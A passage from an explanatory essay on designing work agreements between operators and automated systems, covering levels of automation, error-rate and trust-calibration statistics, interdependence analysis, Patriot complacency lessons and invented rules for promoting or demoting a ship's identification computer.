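Workload also changes the result. When forty vessels are waiting, each second she spends on one delays the others, so a second of her time may count as two. The thresholds then double to 1,000 and 3,000 seconds, so the computer should act alone in more cases and the officer should decide in fewer. This is the reasoning behind a trigger that raises the level of automation when the officer is overloaded. But the rush also makes her likely to miss more of the computer's mistakes, so raising a task to the veto level then may achieve little.

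The example also shows how reliable the computer must be when mistakes are serious. If the officer's error rate stays at 2 percent, the computer acting alone takes less time on average than she does, including time lost to mistakes, whenever its error rate is below 0.02 + 20/C. The limit is about 2.6 percent for a mistake that wastes an hour, and it approaches the officer's 2 percent as C rises. On these terms, a machine must do nearly as well as an advised human before it takes over a serious decision.

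All these calculations include the effort of monitoring, which discussions of human oversight often leave out. *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, 2026) defends the proposition that more human oversight of AI systems means more effort for the user. This favours concentrating oversight on the cases where it prevents the most harm, rather than giving it up.

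### Where the numbers come from and why they mislead

A designer can take the machine's error rate from test logs and the operator's from a simulator, time the decisions, and use past incidents to estimate how serious a mistake would be, but each of these figures can be badly wrong.

The most obvious difficulty is that a small test may not show whether the computer or the officer should decide. If a computer makes four mistakes in a test of 100 vessels, its true error rate could plausibly be between about 1 and 10 percent. At 1 percent, with the other figures unchanged, the computer acting alone would do better than the officer at any value of C. At 10 percent, the officer should decide whenever C exceeds 250 seconds.

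Measuring rare errors takes far more data. To be 95 percent sure that a machine errs in fewer than one case in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 cases without a mistake. At 40 aircraft a watch, that would take 750 watches. In *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, Feary and Roth accept that automation has made safety-critical systems safer and more reliable overall, but say it has also brought new kinds of failure. Rare events with several interacting causes are the hardest to assess. Testing each part separately won't reveal them, because every part may work as intended.

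An error rate also depends on the conditions in which it was measured. The ship's computer in the earlier example mislabels 1 percent of airliners and 30 percent of unknown aircraft. If one aircraft in ten is unknown, its overall error rate is 3.9 percent. If the ship moves to waters where three in ten are unknown, the rate rises to 9.7 percent with the same software. Separate terms for each kind of aircraft avoid this problem, because the rate for each kind hasn't changed. They don't help if the computer gets worse at identifying one kind, for instance because an air force starts flying a new type of aircraft. Tan et al. stress that a system's value depends on whether operators can adjust their reliance as its actual capability changes, as well as on its nominal accuracy.

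Having both a human and a machine check each case is much less reliable than it seems if they make the same mistakes. Suppose the machine errs in 4 percent of cases and the human in 2 percent. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.08 percent of cases, or eight in 10,000. If the human errs only when the machine does, perhaps because both depend on the same faulty radar, both will be wrong in 200 cases in 10,000, which is 25 times as many. Multiplying the two error rates assumes independence, so a designer should first check what information the human and the machine share.

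The cost of a mistake can be harder to settle than its frequency, because no number of seconds of an officer's time is equivalent to shooting down an airliner. But the calculation doesn't always need an exact figure. In the example, we only need to know whether a mistake costs more than 1,500 seconds, and everyone can agree that this one does. If the machine's error rate fell below the officer's, however, a very large C would favour letting the machine decide alone, and many people would still object. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo hold that people should always keep some oversight of lethal systems and be able to override them, partly because the commander's goals may change and something may happen that the automation can't handle. Someone who shares that view should write it into the agreement as an upper limit on the level of automation, and use the calculation only to choose among the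 levels within that limit.

Measuring consequences in seconds of operator time also obscures who bears them. The ship's crew save the 20 seconds, while much of the harm from a wrong label falls on the fishing boat when an armed patrol comes alongside. If only the crew estimate C, they will probably set it too low.

Given these doubts, the designer should repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible value of each figure. If the same level comes out best every time, errors in the data don't matter much. If the best level changes, the agreement should use the more cautious one until there is better evidence. The same applies to methods that reduce everything to one score. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an "automation matrix" for choosing which of a soldier's tasks to automate first. It weights each task's importance, its links to other tasks and the expected workload,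 then combines the weights into a single number. Such a score is convenient for planning research, but a high workload could outweigh a danger that ought to rule out automation.

### Inagaki's models of who should decide

The worked example assumes that the officer has 20 seconds. Inagaki has studied what should happen when an operator has almost no time. His best-known case is an engine failure during take-off. Up to a speed called V1, the pilot should normally stop. Beyond V1, the runway may be too short to stop on, so the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing.

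The rule is simple but hard to follow, because the pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide and start braking. At 140 knots, an airliner covers 144 metres of runway in two seconds. The alert may also be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel much like an engine failure.

Inagaki built a probability model to compare the expected loss with the pilot or the computer in charge. In the model, the sensor can give a false alert, the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, and the harm from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances. The pilot should have authority well below V1, where there is time to think and a mistaken stop does little harm. Very close to V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot might be unsure whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, who should have it depends on the situation. Neither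 party should therefore hold authority throughout the take-off, and an agreement could specify in advance the speed at which it passes to the computer.

The model also suggests that a better display could keep the pilot in charge throughout. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so pilots have to interpret it under pressure. The display could show "Go" or "Abort" instead. When Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested this in an experiment, decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority passed between pilot and computer.

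The best level can depend on how success is measured, so a designer has to decide what matters most before choosing one. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency procedure for a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear power station. They compared levels five (approval), six (veto) and seven, at which the computer acts and then informs the operator. Inagaki reports that the veto level gave the shortest expected completion time, while level seven was best for the operator's mental workload. These were computer simulations with modelled operators, so they can't show how a real crew would behave.

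Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, apply the same kind of reasoning to driving. The car in front brakes hard and the driver doesn't react. The computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. Its chance of preventing an accident is then:

- With a warning: P(it detects the danger) × P(it detects that the driver isn't braking) × P(the driver responds to the warning)
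- With automatic braking: P(it detects the danger) × P(it detects that the driver isn't braking)

With invented success rates of 95, 99 and 80 percent for the three steps, the warning prevents about 75 percent of accidents. Automatic braking prevents about 94 percent because it doesn't need the third step. Braking can never do worse than the warning on this measure, because it removes a step that might fail.

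The choice also depends on false alarms. A computer that sees danger on a clear road will respond needlessly just as often whether it warns or brakes, but sudden braking may cause the driver behind to run into the car. Suppose that in 10,000 situations there is one real emergency with an inattentive driver, and that the computer wrongly sees danger in one safe situation in 1,000. It will then intervene needlessly about ten times for every real emergency. Over those 10,000 situations, automatic braking prevents 0.19 more accidents than the warning does, but it replaces ten needless warnings with ten needless stops. It is worth having only if the harm of an accident is more than about 53 times the extra harm of a needless stop over a needless warning. This is very likely true for a serious crash, but it can't be determined from the formulas for preventing accidents.

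Inagaki and Sheridan note that the computer could reduce false alarms by waiting for more information before judging the situation. Waiting suits automatic braking better than a warning, because a late warning leaves the driver less time to react. They also assume that the computer's two judgements fail independently, which seems reasonable here because one concerns the road and the other the brake pedal.

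In their other case, the driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer can warn him, stiffen the steering wheel so he has to push harder, or block the manoeuvre. Blocking prevents the most accidents but also does the most harm when the computer is wrong, because it stops the driver from making a safe lane change. The computer has to infer his intention early, for instance from glances in the mirror, which is less certain than sensing whether he has pressed a pedal.

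Drivers who tried both kinds of help in a simulator accepted automatic braking well but didn't fully accept blocked steering, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but may resist when it prevents something they want to do. They suggest the stiffer wheel, which the driver can overcome, as a compromise. In a working agreement, a term that lets the machine overrule a deliberate act probably needs clearer consent than one that lets it do what the person failed to do. It also needs a legal basis. Inagaki and Sheridan quote the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances, and point out that automatic intervention would break a rule that a human must always be in control.

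The evidence is also mixed on who should change the level of automation during work. Inagaki cites one experiment in which people managed resources more efficiently when they chose when to switch on automation. In others, leaving the choice to the computer worked better when workload changed abruptly, and tired people were less likely to switch on automation when they were supposed to. An operator might therefore reasonably choose her own levels when workload is steady and agree to automatic changes for sudden surges and the end of a long shift.

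### When the work doesn't split into tasks

All these calculations assume that one party does a task while the other at most watches, but in much joint work both act together. When two people carry a stretcher downstairs, each adjusts to the other at every step, so an error rate for either one alone means little. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2010) argues that the way people and machines depend on each other in such work should shape how much autonomy the machine has. On this view, a designer should consider that relationship before assigning tasks.

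According to Aerospace America, the aviation researcher Amy Pritchett similarly argued that aviation still treats autonomy as an independent actor that "grabs the controls" and reduces people to passive overseers. She considers this the wrong model for a system as tightly connected as global airspace, where even human pilots can't take off and do whatever they want.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presents a method called interdependence analysis. The designer breaks the job into steps and lists the capacities each step requires, such as sensing, judging or lifting. For each capacity, she uses four colours to rate how well one party could do the work and how much the other could support it, then swaps the roles and rates them again.

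| Colour | Party doing the work | Party supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it all | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it all, but not with complete reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Can contribute but needs help | Must help, or the work will fail |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

Dependence is "hard" if the work can't succeed without the other party and "soft" if the other party only makes it better. Here is an invented analysis of identifying an unknown aircraft from a ship.

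| Step | Computer does it, officer supports | Officer does it, computer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the aircraft on radar | Green; she can't help | Orange; its help is essential |
| Compare it with filed flight plans | Yellow; she could catch errors | Green; it could save her time |
| Question the pilot by radio | Red | Green; it could save her time by drafting questions |
| Judge what the pilot intends | Orange; her help is essential | Yellow; it could catch errors |

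This table shows several things that a designer would miss by treating identification as a single task. The officer can judge what the pilot intends, but she depends entirely on the computer to track the aircraft. If the radar track is wrong, her judgement will probably be wrong too, so their errors aren't independent. The computer can't identify the aircraft alone either, because it can't question the pilot. If it were given the whole task at the SYSTEM level, it would have to label the aircraft without a radio reply, which may be acceptable for airliners but not for an unknown aircraft.

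The support ratings also indicate what the parties have a duty to tell each other, which is the part of an agreement that a calculation of reliability and cost covers least. The officer can catch errors in the comparison with flight plans only if she can see which plan the computer has chosen. She also has to record what the pilot said on the radio, or the computer can't help her judge his intentions.

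Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, extend the method because a party that can do a job may still not do it. They add ratings for willingness and for outside conditions, which include permissions. Willingness can depend on the role. Someone may be happy to carry a light box alone and annoyed to carry it with a robot, but welcome the robot's help with a heavy one. The human can use the rating for outside conditions to rule out tasks that the machine is able to do, such as holding a gun or deciding whom to save. These exclusions amount to an upper bound on the machine's role, which the designer can write down before anyone discusses error rates.

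The evidence for these methods is still thin. Centeio Jorge and colleagues evaluated their table in interviews with two pairs of participants and a focus group of five experts, using a search-and-rescue scenario. They concluded that the table could help people make decisions and discuss team design, but that designers have to weigh its usefulness against the effort of filling it in. Nobody compared teams designed with the table to teams designed without it. In one of her dissertation studies, Centeio Jorge found that people wanted robots to take their preferences into account in ordinary work but put efficiency first in urgent situations. A rescue team might therefore consider its members' preferences when planning an exercise but not during a fire.

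Interdependence analysis shows that the officer could make the computer's labels more reliable. It doesn't establish whether her help is worth 20 seconds, who decides when the two disagree, or when the computer may go ahead without her. Someone still has to settle those questions in a working agreement before the watch begins.

The objection does require designers to change how they collect their figures. They can't predict how well a pair will perform by testing the person and the machine separately. An officer who is 98 percent reliable and a computer that is 96 percent reliable may do better together than either alone, or worse if each relies on the other to check. Designers therefore need to get the error rates in the worked example from trials of the two working together at each proposed level. The terms should then cover how the two depend on each other as well as how they divide the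 work. For example, the term "The officer judges what the pilot intends" should also require the computer to show her how old its last radar reading is, and allow her to leave the aircraft unlabelled if the reading is too old.

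## Starting at low levels to calibrate trust

The best estimates of error rates come from trials of an operator and a machine working together, but nobody has such figures for a new machine. A common answer is to start with the machine only advising, while the operator compares its advice with her own judgement. Her organisation then raises the limits on automation as the machine's record grows. A naval officer might spend her first weeks labelling every aircraft herself, with the computer's labels beside her own. If its labels for airliners are right, she lets it label airliners subject to her veto, and later perhaps without alerting her.

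Starting at a low level of automation gives the organisation evidence about the machine while a wrong suggestion does harm only if the operator accepts it. It should also calibrate the operator's trust, so that she knows where the machine tends to go wrong before it can act alone. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, by de Visser, Momen and colleagues, presents a model in which teammates consider their current formal work agreements when they assess the risk of working together, and then decide how far to trust each other. They can also propose new agreements to reduce the risk.

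### What the argument takes for granted

| Step | Assumption | How it can fail on the ship |
|---|---|---|
| The officer judges an aircraft and compares her answer with the computer's | She forms her own view first | She reads the computer's label and agrees with it |
| She learns which answer was right | Errors are visible and feedback arrives | The aircraft flies on and nobody confirms what it was |
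| Her trust moves towards the computer's record | People give successes and failures their proper weight | One glaring mistake outweighs fifty correct labels |
| Her organisation raises the bounds | The record carries over to higher levels | She judges advice well but is bad at watching announcements |

An operator who has had automated advice from her first day may never develop her own judgement to compare it with. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better than their peers during practice, but 17 percent worse in exams without it than students who had never used it. A new operator may therefore need to start below the advisory level, with no automated help.

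Feedback is harder to arrange at sea than in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the right answer. The officer's own labels are a poor substitute because she makes mistakes too. If she mislabels 2 percent of aircraft and the computer never errs, they will disagree on six of every 300 aircraft, and she may count all six against the computer. If both make the same mistake, comparing their labels won't reveal it. Somebody has to check a sample of the labels by other means, such as flight plans or a radio call, including some where the two agreed.

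De Visser and colleagues summarise an experiment in which people supervising uncrewed aircraft worked with four automated agents, one of which was unreliable in some conditions. Participants who received feedback calibrated their trust better than those who didn't. But they also trusted the three faultless agents less when the fourth was unreliable than when all four were faultless. An officer who catches the computer mislabelling a fishing boat may likewise start to doubt its labels for airliners, even if its record on airliners is perfect.

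### How many correct cases are enough

Suppose the computer has labelled 50 aircraft and got all 50 right. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)⁵⁰. At an error rate of 6 percent this is about 4.5 percent, so a machine that mislabels roughly one aircraft in 17 could still produce a perfect record with some luck. The 95 percent upper limit is the error rate at which the chance of a perfect record falls to 5 percent. For n faultless cases, it is the solution of

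(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The table applies the formula to a ship that meets 40 aircraft a watch, of which 36 are airliners and 4 are unknown.

| Faultless cases | Upper limit on the error rate | Watches needed for airliners | Watches needed for unknown aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 | 3 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 2 | 13 |
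| 100 | 3.0% | 3 | 25 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9 | 75 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 84 | 750 |

Evidence builds up most slowly for the unusual cases, where the officer most needs it. After nine watches she has good reason to trust the computer with airliners, but it has labelled only 36 unknown aircraft, so its error rate on those could still be about 8 percent. A promotion rule that counts all aircraft together would hide this uncertainty.

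The number of cases a rule should require depends on how serious a mistake would be. In the earlier calculation for a mistake that wastes an hour, the computer could act alone if its error rate was below about 2.6 percent. It takes about 115 cases without an error to establish that. A commander who needs an error rate below one in 1,000 can't realistically get enough evidence from one ship, and would have to combine records from a fleet or use a simulator.

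Requiring a perfect record can also reject good machines. A computer that errs in 1 percent of cases has only a 5 percent chance of completing 300 without a mistake, and even one that errs in 0.1 percent of cases fails about a quarter of the time. A fairer rule allows a few mistakes in a longer trial. To put the upper limit on the error rate at 1 percent, testers need about 470 cases if there is one mistake and about 630 if there are two.

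The trial needs a fixed start and length. If the officer promotes the computer as soon as she sees 50 correct labels in a row, a computer that is wrong 5 percent of the time will qualify after an average of about 240 cases. The cases also have to be reasonably independent and typical of the work to come. Fifty sightings of the same daily flight are not much better evidence than one, and a software update may make the old record irrelevant.

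### How trust responds to a record

People form a judgment of an assistant long before they have seen 300 cases. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed four introductory questions and a final one with an AI assistant that argued for an answer. Depending on the condition, the assistant was helpful, unhelpful or a mixture of both. Participants then rated the helpful assistant's reliability at 4.1 out of 7, the mixed one's at 3.9 and the unhelpful one's at 2.5. A few questions were enough for them to give the unhelpful assistant a lower rating, but they rated the mixed one almost as highly as the helpful one. The conversations also didn't improve their answers to the final question, with 51 percent correct beforehand and 47 percent afterwards. Participants were less confident on that question, which the researchers think made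 them easier to sway.

Failures change trust more than successes do. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), which followed 75 people over 40 trials, traces this finding to Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee and Moray's participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to manual or automatic. They completed ten training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust fell after these faults and recovered slowly.

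Giving failures more weight is partly rational, because a mistake by a machine that is nearly always right should change our estimate of its error rate far more than a success does. A simple way to estimate that rate is to add one to the number of mistakes, add two to the number of cases, and divide the first by the second. After 50 correct labels, the estimate is 1/52, or 1.9 percent. Another correct label barely changes it, but a mistake nearly doubles it to 2/53, or 3.8 percent.

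However, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites research on "algorithm aversion", in which a few visible errors reduce trust by more than the evidence warrants and people stop relying on software that is better than they are. The damage can last, because someone who has switched off the computer no longer sees when it is right. This is a serious objection to starting low, since the operator sees every mistake while the machine still has few successes to offset it. A lower bound on automation is a partial remedy. If the agreement keeps the computer at a level where it still shows its answers, the officer can ignore them for a month and still have a record to review.

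Falling trust may still be well calibrated, though. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), people's trust in an AI model declined over 15 cases. The researchers tried to relate these changes to objective indicators of the model's trustworthiness but couldn't get reliable estimates, so the decline could have been healthy learning or an overreaction.

Trust also depends on the operator's prior experience. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes test pilots whose trust in a self-flying aircraft grew during level flight, turns, climbs and descents. They probably had some trust in it already from years of using ordinary autopilots. During tests that required rollercoaster-like motions, however, they accepted larger and more frequent movements when they flew the aircraft themselves than when the automation flew it, although they knew that the automation had finer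 control. The trust they had gained in cruising flight didn't fully carry over to these manoeuvres.

Earlier experience can also distort trust in a new machine. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust in autonomous systems, reports an experiment with armed ground robots of low, medium and high ability. Operators were more likely to use the medium robot if they had first encountered the high-ability one rather than the low-ability one. If an organisation starts its trial with an unfinished version of the software, people may therefore underuse the finished one.

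### Whether the level itself affects trust

There is some evidence that mistakes reduce trust less at low levels of automation. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) compared four levels of automation in "smart environments", with mild and more intense conflicts between user and system. Conflicts reduced trust more at the higher levels. If this holds for other work, it is better for users to encounter a machine's early faults while it is only advising.

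A higher level of automation can also increase trust even when the machine is no more reliable. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether the aircraft would come too close. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts by sending one of the aircraft higher. Both versions dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six.

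Students with the more automated version trusted it considerably more. They noticed about as many of the automation's missed conflicts as the other group did, but took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve them. An airliner at 510 knots covers 1.7 nautical miles in that time, about a third of the minimum separation in the experiment. The students may have trusted this version more partly because it was more useful, since the simpler one also highlighted pairs of aircraft that would pass safely. Still, the result suggests that raising a machine's level of automation could itself increase an operator's trust, just when she needs to watch for new kinds of mistake.

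Griffiths and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Onnasch and others that found a similar pattern across many experiments. As automation increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people became less aware of the situation and worse at taking over after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Starting low doesn't remove the problem, because once the bounds have gone up, the officer is working at a high level of automation like anyone else and may be out of practice when the computer fails.

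More automation doesn't always make operators less aware of the situation or less able to take over. In 2020 Tatasciore and colleagues had students track vessels around a simulated submarine with no automation, with automation that gathered and analysed information, or with automation that recommended decisions. The recommendations improved performance and lowered workload, and didn't reduce awareness of the situation any more than the lower degree of automation did. Students could also take the work back when the automation stopped or gave wrong advice. Some tasks may therefore be safe to start at a fairly high level, and starting them low would only waste time.

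None of these experiments tests the claim that starting low calibrates trust. To test it, researchers would have to vary the starting level and then compare people at the same later level. A search found no such experiment. The students in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment all practised manually for half an hour before they got any automation. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) compares a medication aid that asks for confirmation with one that acts but lets the user undo the action and one that is fully automatic. It examines how people respond to each level, rather than how they should move from one to another.

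*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned study in which about 100 people will play a game, sorting shapes on a conveyor belt with a robot that can handle 20, 50 or 80 percent of them in time. Players can change how much of the work they give the robot whenever they like, and they report their trust after every 20 shapes. This should show how closely trust and delegation follow the robot's ability. But everyone starts with nothing delegated, so the study can't show whether that is the best starting level.

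A direct test of starting at low levels would compare three groups using the same software. One would work with advice for 300 cases and then move to the veto level, another would use the veto level from the start, and a third would work without help before moving to it. The researchers would plant mistakes and count how many each group caught. If the first and third groups did equally well, practice at the task would be enough, without comparing advice. The researchers should repeat the count some weeks later, because an advantage that fades within days would hardly justify a slow start.

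### Complacency and the US Army's air defence crews

A long run of correct answers is a reason to raise the level of automation, but it also makes checking seem like a waste of time. In simulated battles, people followed an automated aid's wrong recommendations more readily when the aid was usually right. An operator who started at a low level of automation and watched the computer get 300 cases right may be less vigilant at case 301 than a newcomer with no record to rely on.

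Judging advice is also different work from supervising action. At an advisory level, an officer identifies one aircraft herself and compares her answer with the system's. At the veto level, she watches the system announce a series of actions, nearly all of them correct, and has to stop the rare wrong one in time. Advisory work gives her practice at identifying aircraft, which she needs at the veto level, but none at staying alert or taking over quickly. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory primer on air defence crews, reports that even highly motivated people struggle to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

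The primer describes an example of starting at a high level of automation. Crews of the Patriot missile system can work in a semi-automatic mode or switch to an automatic one. In both Gulf wars, Patriot engaged ballistic missiles in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode". Hawley and colleagues regard these engagements as successes, but the system also misclassified tracks, leading to what the primer calls an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, particularly in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That year, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

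Boards of inquiry concluded that training had contributed, and criticised practices that "emphasize rote drills rather than high-level judgment". Crews learned facts and rules in the classroom, and in the simulator they learned which buttons to press. They had much less practice in working out what to do in a particular situation. Hawley and colleagues describe the result as a drill in which a crew member who sees X does Y. A crew trained this way has little judgement of its own to check the computer's labels against, so it can hardly be expected to notice when one is wrong.

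Two points from Hawley and colleagues favour starting at a low level of automation. They repeat Wiener and Curry's advice to train operators in manual operation before automated operation, so that operators have a basis for comparing the two. They also expect a debugging period whenever a new system enters service, because automation rarely performs as well as first promised and users have to find out what it can really do.

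Lisanne Bainbridge warned that the first supervisors of an automated system may be relying on skills they acquired as manual operators, which their successors won't have. If a navy starts a new computer at a low level and then permanently raises the bounds, only the officers serving at the time will have calibrated their trust in it. The computer will still be new to a recruit who joins five years later. Each officer therefore needs her own period at a low level, however good the ship's record is.

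The Patriot case is still weak evidence for starting low. The primer doesn't compare crews who trained in different ways or reconstruct the incidents, so it can't show that better-prepared crews would have held their fire. It also acknowledges that fast missiles make automation unavoidable. An army could try allowing a high level of automation against ballistic missiles and a low one against aircraft, but this works only if the system can tell them apart. If it classifies a friendly aircraft as a missile, it will apply the more permissive rule to a track that needs a human decision.

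### Planned failures, warnings and displayed confidence

Trainers can try to reduce complacency by deliberately exposing trainees to automation failures. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. In training, some participants encountered faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while others only heard that it might fail. Those who had experienced the missed alarms became less complacent about alarms and overlooked fewer faults afterwards. But they were no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses, and they followed wrong ones just as often.

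A larger experiment by Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) also found that such lessons are narrow. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process with an automatic repair facility. The facility worked perfectly for one group, sometimes misdiagnosed faults for another, and sometimes missed faults for a third. A week later, everyone spent three hours with automation that made both kinds of error. Participants who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept wrong diagnoses. In general, misdiagnoses caused many more operator errors than missed faults did.

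The groups trusted the automation to different degrees after training, but these differences disappeared during the test. It is reassuring that a bad first experience didn't lower people's trust permanently. But the result is a problem for starting at low levels, which relies on early lessons lasting. Three hours of new experience cancelled what three and a half hours of training had taught people about trust, so an operator whose trust is well calibrated may not stay that way without continued feedback.

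Trainers should therefore include each kind of failure that matters and repeat the exercise. On the ship, that means both unknown aircraft labelled neutral and aircraft with no label. Hawley and colleagues recommend realistic scenarios followed by a review of what the crew did and why. They also point out that no training programme can simulate a fault nobody has thought of.

Telling people about a machine's weaknesses takes less effort than staging failures. Kraus (2019) found in *The More You Know* that trust in highly automated driving dipped after a malfunction and then recovered. Drivers who knew the system's limits beforehand showed no such dip. Information seems to protect people against overreacting to early errors. Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that information does less to make people check the automation, since a general warning that failures might occur didn't work as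 well as experiencing them.

An explanation after a mistake can also restore trust. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people worked with a robot that did something that lowered their trust. By the end, the 19 who received an explanation had an average trust score of 7.89, nearly back to its earlier level, while the other 19 averaged 6.21. But an explanation doesn't make the robot more reliable, so if the fault is still there, the people who regained their trust are the worse calibrated group. De Visser and colleagues add that attempts to repair or dampen trust don't always work.

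The machine can also display how confident it is in each answer, so that the operator doesn't have to treat all its answers alike. In 2006 McGuirl and Sarter found that pilots using an aid for simulated icing emergencies had fewer stalls when the aid continually displayed its confidence. About nine in ten of the labels marked "90 percent" should be right, and the organisation can check this with the same records it uses for promotion. A display like this would help the officer decide which of forty announcements to look at first, but it wouldn't help with mistakes the computer makes confidently.

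*Adjust for Trust* (2025) explores adapting a system's help to the user's current trust. Its hypotheses are that people with high trust accept more wrong recommendations and people with low trust reject more correct ones. The software could give a trusting officer reasons to doubt a label and a sceptical officer reasons to believe it. This would be an attempt to influence officers' opinions of the software, so they should at least know about it and agree to it beforehand.

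### Rules for moving up and down

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes giving an AI assistant called CyberAlly more autonomy in stages in a simulated security operations centre, where analysts watch a computer network for attacks. At first, a person reviewed every alert it flagged. As it proved accurate at tasks such as classifying phishing emails, the analysts moved to supervising its routine classifications. Later it could isolate computers and quarantine known threats with partial or full autonomy, under specific rules of engagement. The stages are sensible, but accuracy at classifying phishing emails is no evidence that an assistant will isolate the right computer.

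The following terms are invented. They cover how the ship's computer labels airliners.

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Up from advice to veto | At most one wrong label in 470 airliners, checked against flight plans, and the officer catches enough planted mistakes to make her veto worthwhile |
| Up from veto to acting alone | At most two wrong labels in the next 630, checked by a second officer |
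| Down one level | Two wrong labels in any batch of 50 that the second officer has checked |
| Down to advice at once | One dangerous mistake, a major software update or a move to unfamiliar waters |
| New officer on watch | She starts with manual work and then advice, whatever the ship's record |

The computer is demoted much faster than it is promoted because an unnecessary demotion only takes up some of the officer's time, while an undeserved promotion lets through wrong labels that she may never see. If the computer's error rate rose to 10 percent, a batch of 50 would trigger the demotion rule about 97 percent of the time. A computer with a 1 percent error rate would trigger it by chance in about 9 percent of batches, which is a tolerable nuisance.

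These figures depend on having a second officer. If none were available, and the crew counted only the mistakes the first officer noticed at the veto level, where she catches a quarter of them, a computer with a 10 percent error rate would appear to have one of 2.5 percent. The rule would then demote it after only 36 percent of batches. At the level where the computer acts without alerting her, she would notice almost nothing, and the rule would hardly ever demote it. As the level of automation rises, the operator sees fewer of the machine's mistakes, so the organisation has to replace her observations with independent checks.

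A user's reported trust is a poor substitute for such checks. Griffiths and colleagues found that students caught more of the conflicts the software missed when they trusted it more than usual. An earlier experiment by the same team had found that higher trust than usual made people slower to resolve such conflicts. Until researchers understand the difference, there is little reason to adopt a rule that raises a machine's level of automation when its user says she trusts it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites recent reviews reporting that the field still has no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance over repeated use.

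Leaving every change to the operator also has drawbacks. In five experiments with 154 people in total, about 95 percent of participants had a favourite level of automation, usually an intermediate one, and used it more than half the time. *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019) reports that people performed better on detection tasks when researchers assigned the level than when participants could choose among four. People may therefore keep a comfortable level long after the evidence supports changing it. A reasonable compromise is for the organisation to propose raising the level based on the checked record, while the officer can refuse an increase or lower the level at any time.

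Moving back down also works only if the officer can still do the work. If the computer were suddenly demoted after a year of labelling every airliner, she would have to label 36 of them a watch herself, probably on a day when something had already gone wrong. Hawley and colleagues recommend regular simulator sessions for the parts of a job that automation has taken over. The agreement could also set aside one watch a month on which she labels everything herself before looking at the computer's answers. This would keep up her skill and add 40 independent comparisons to the record.
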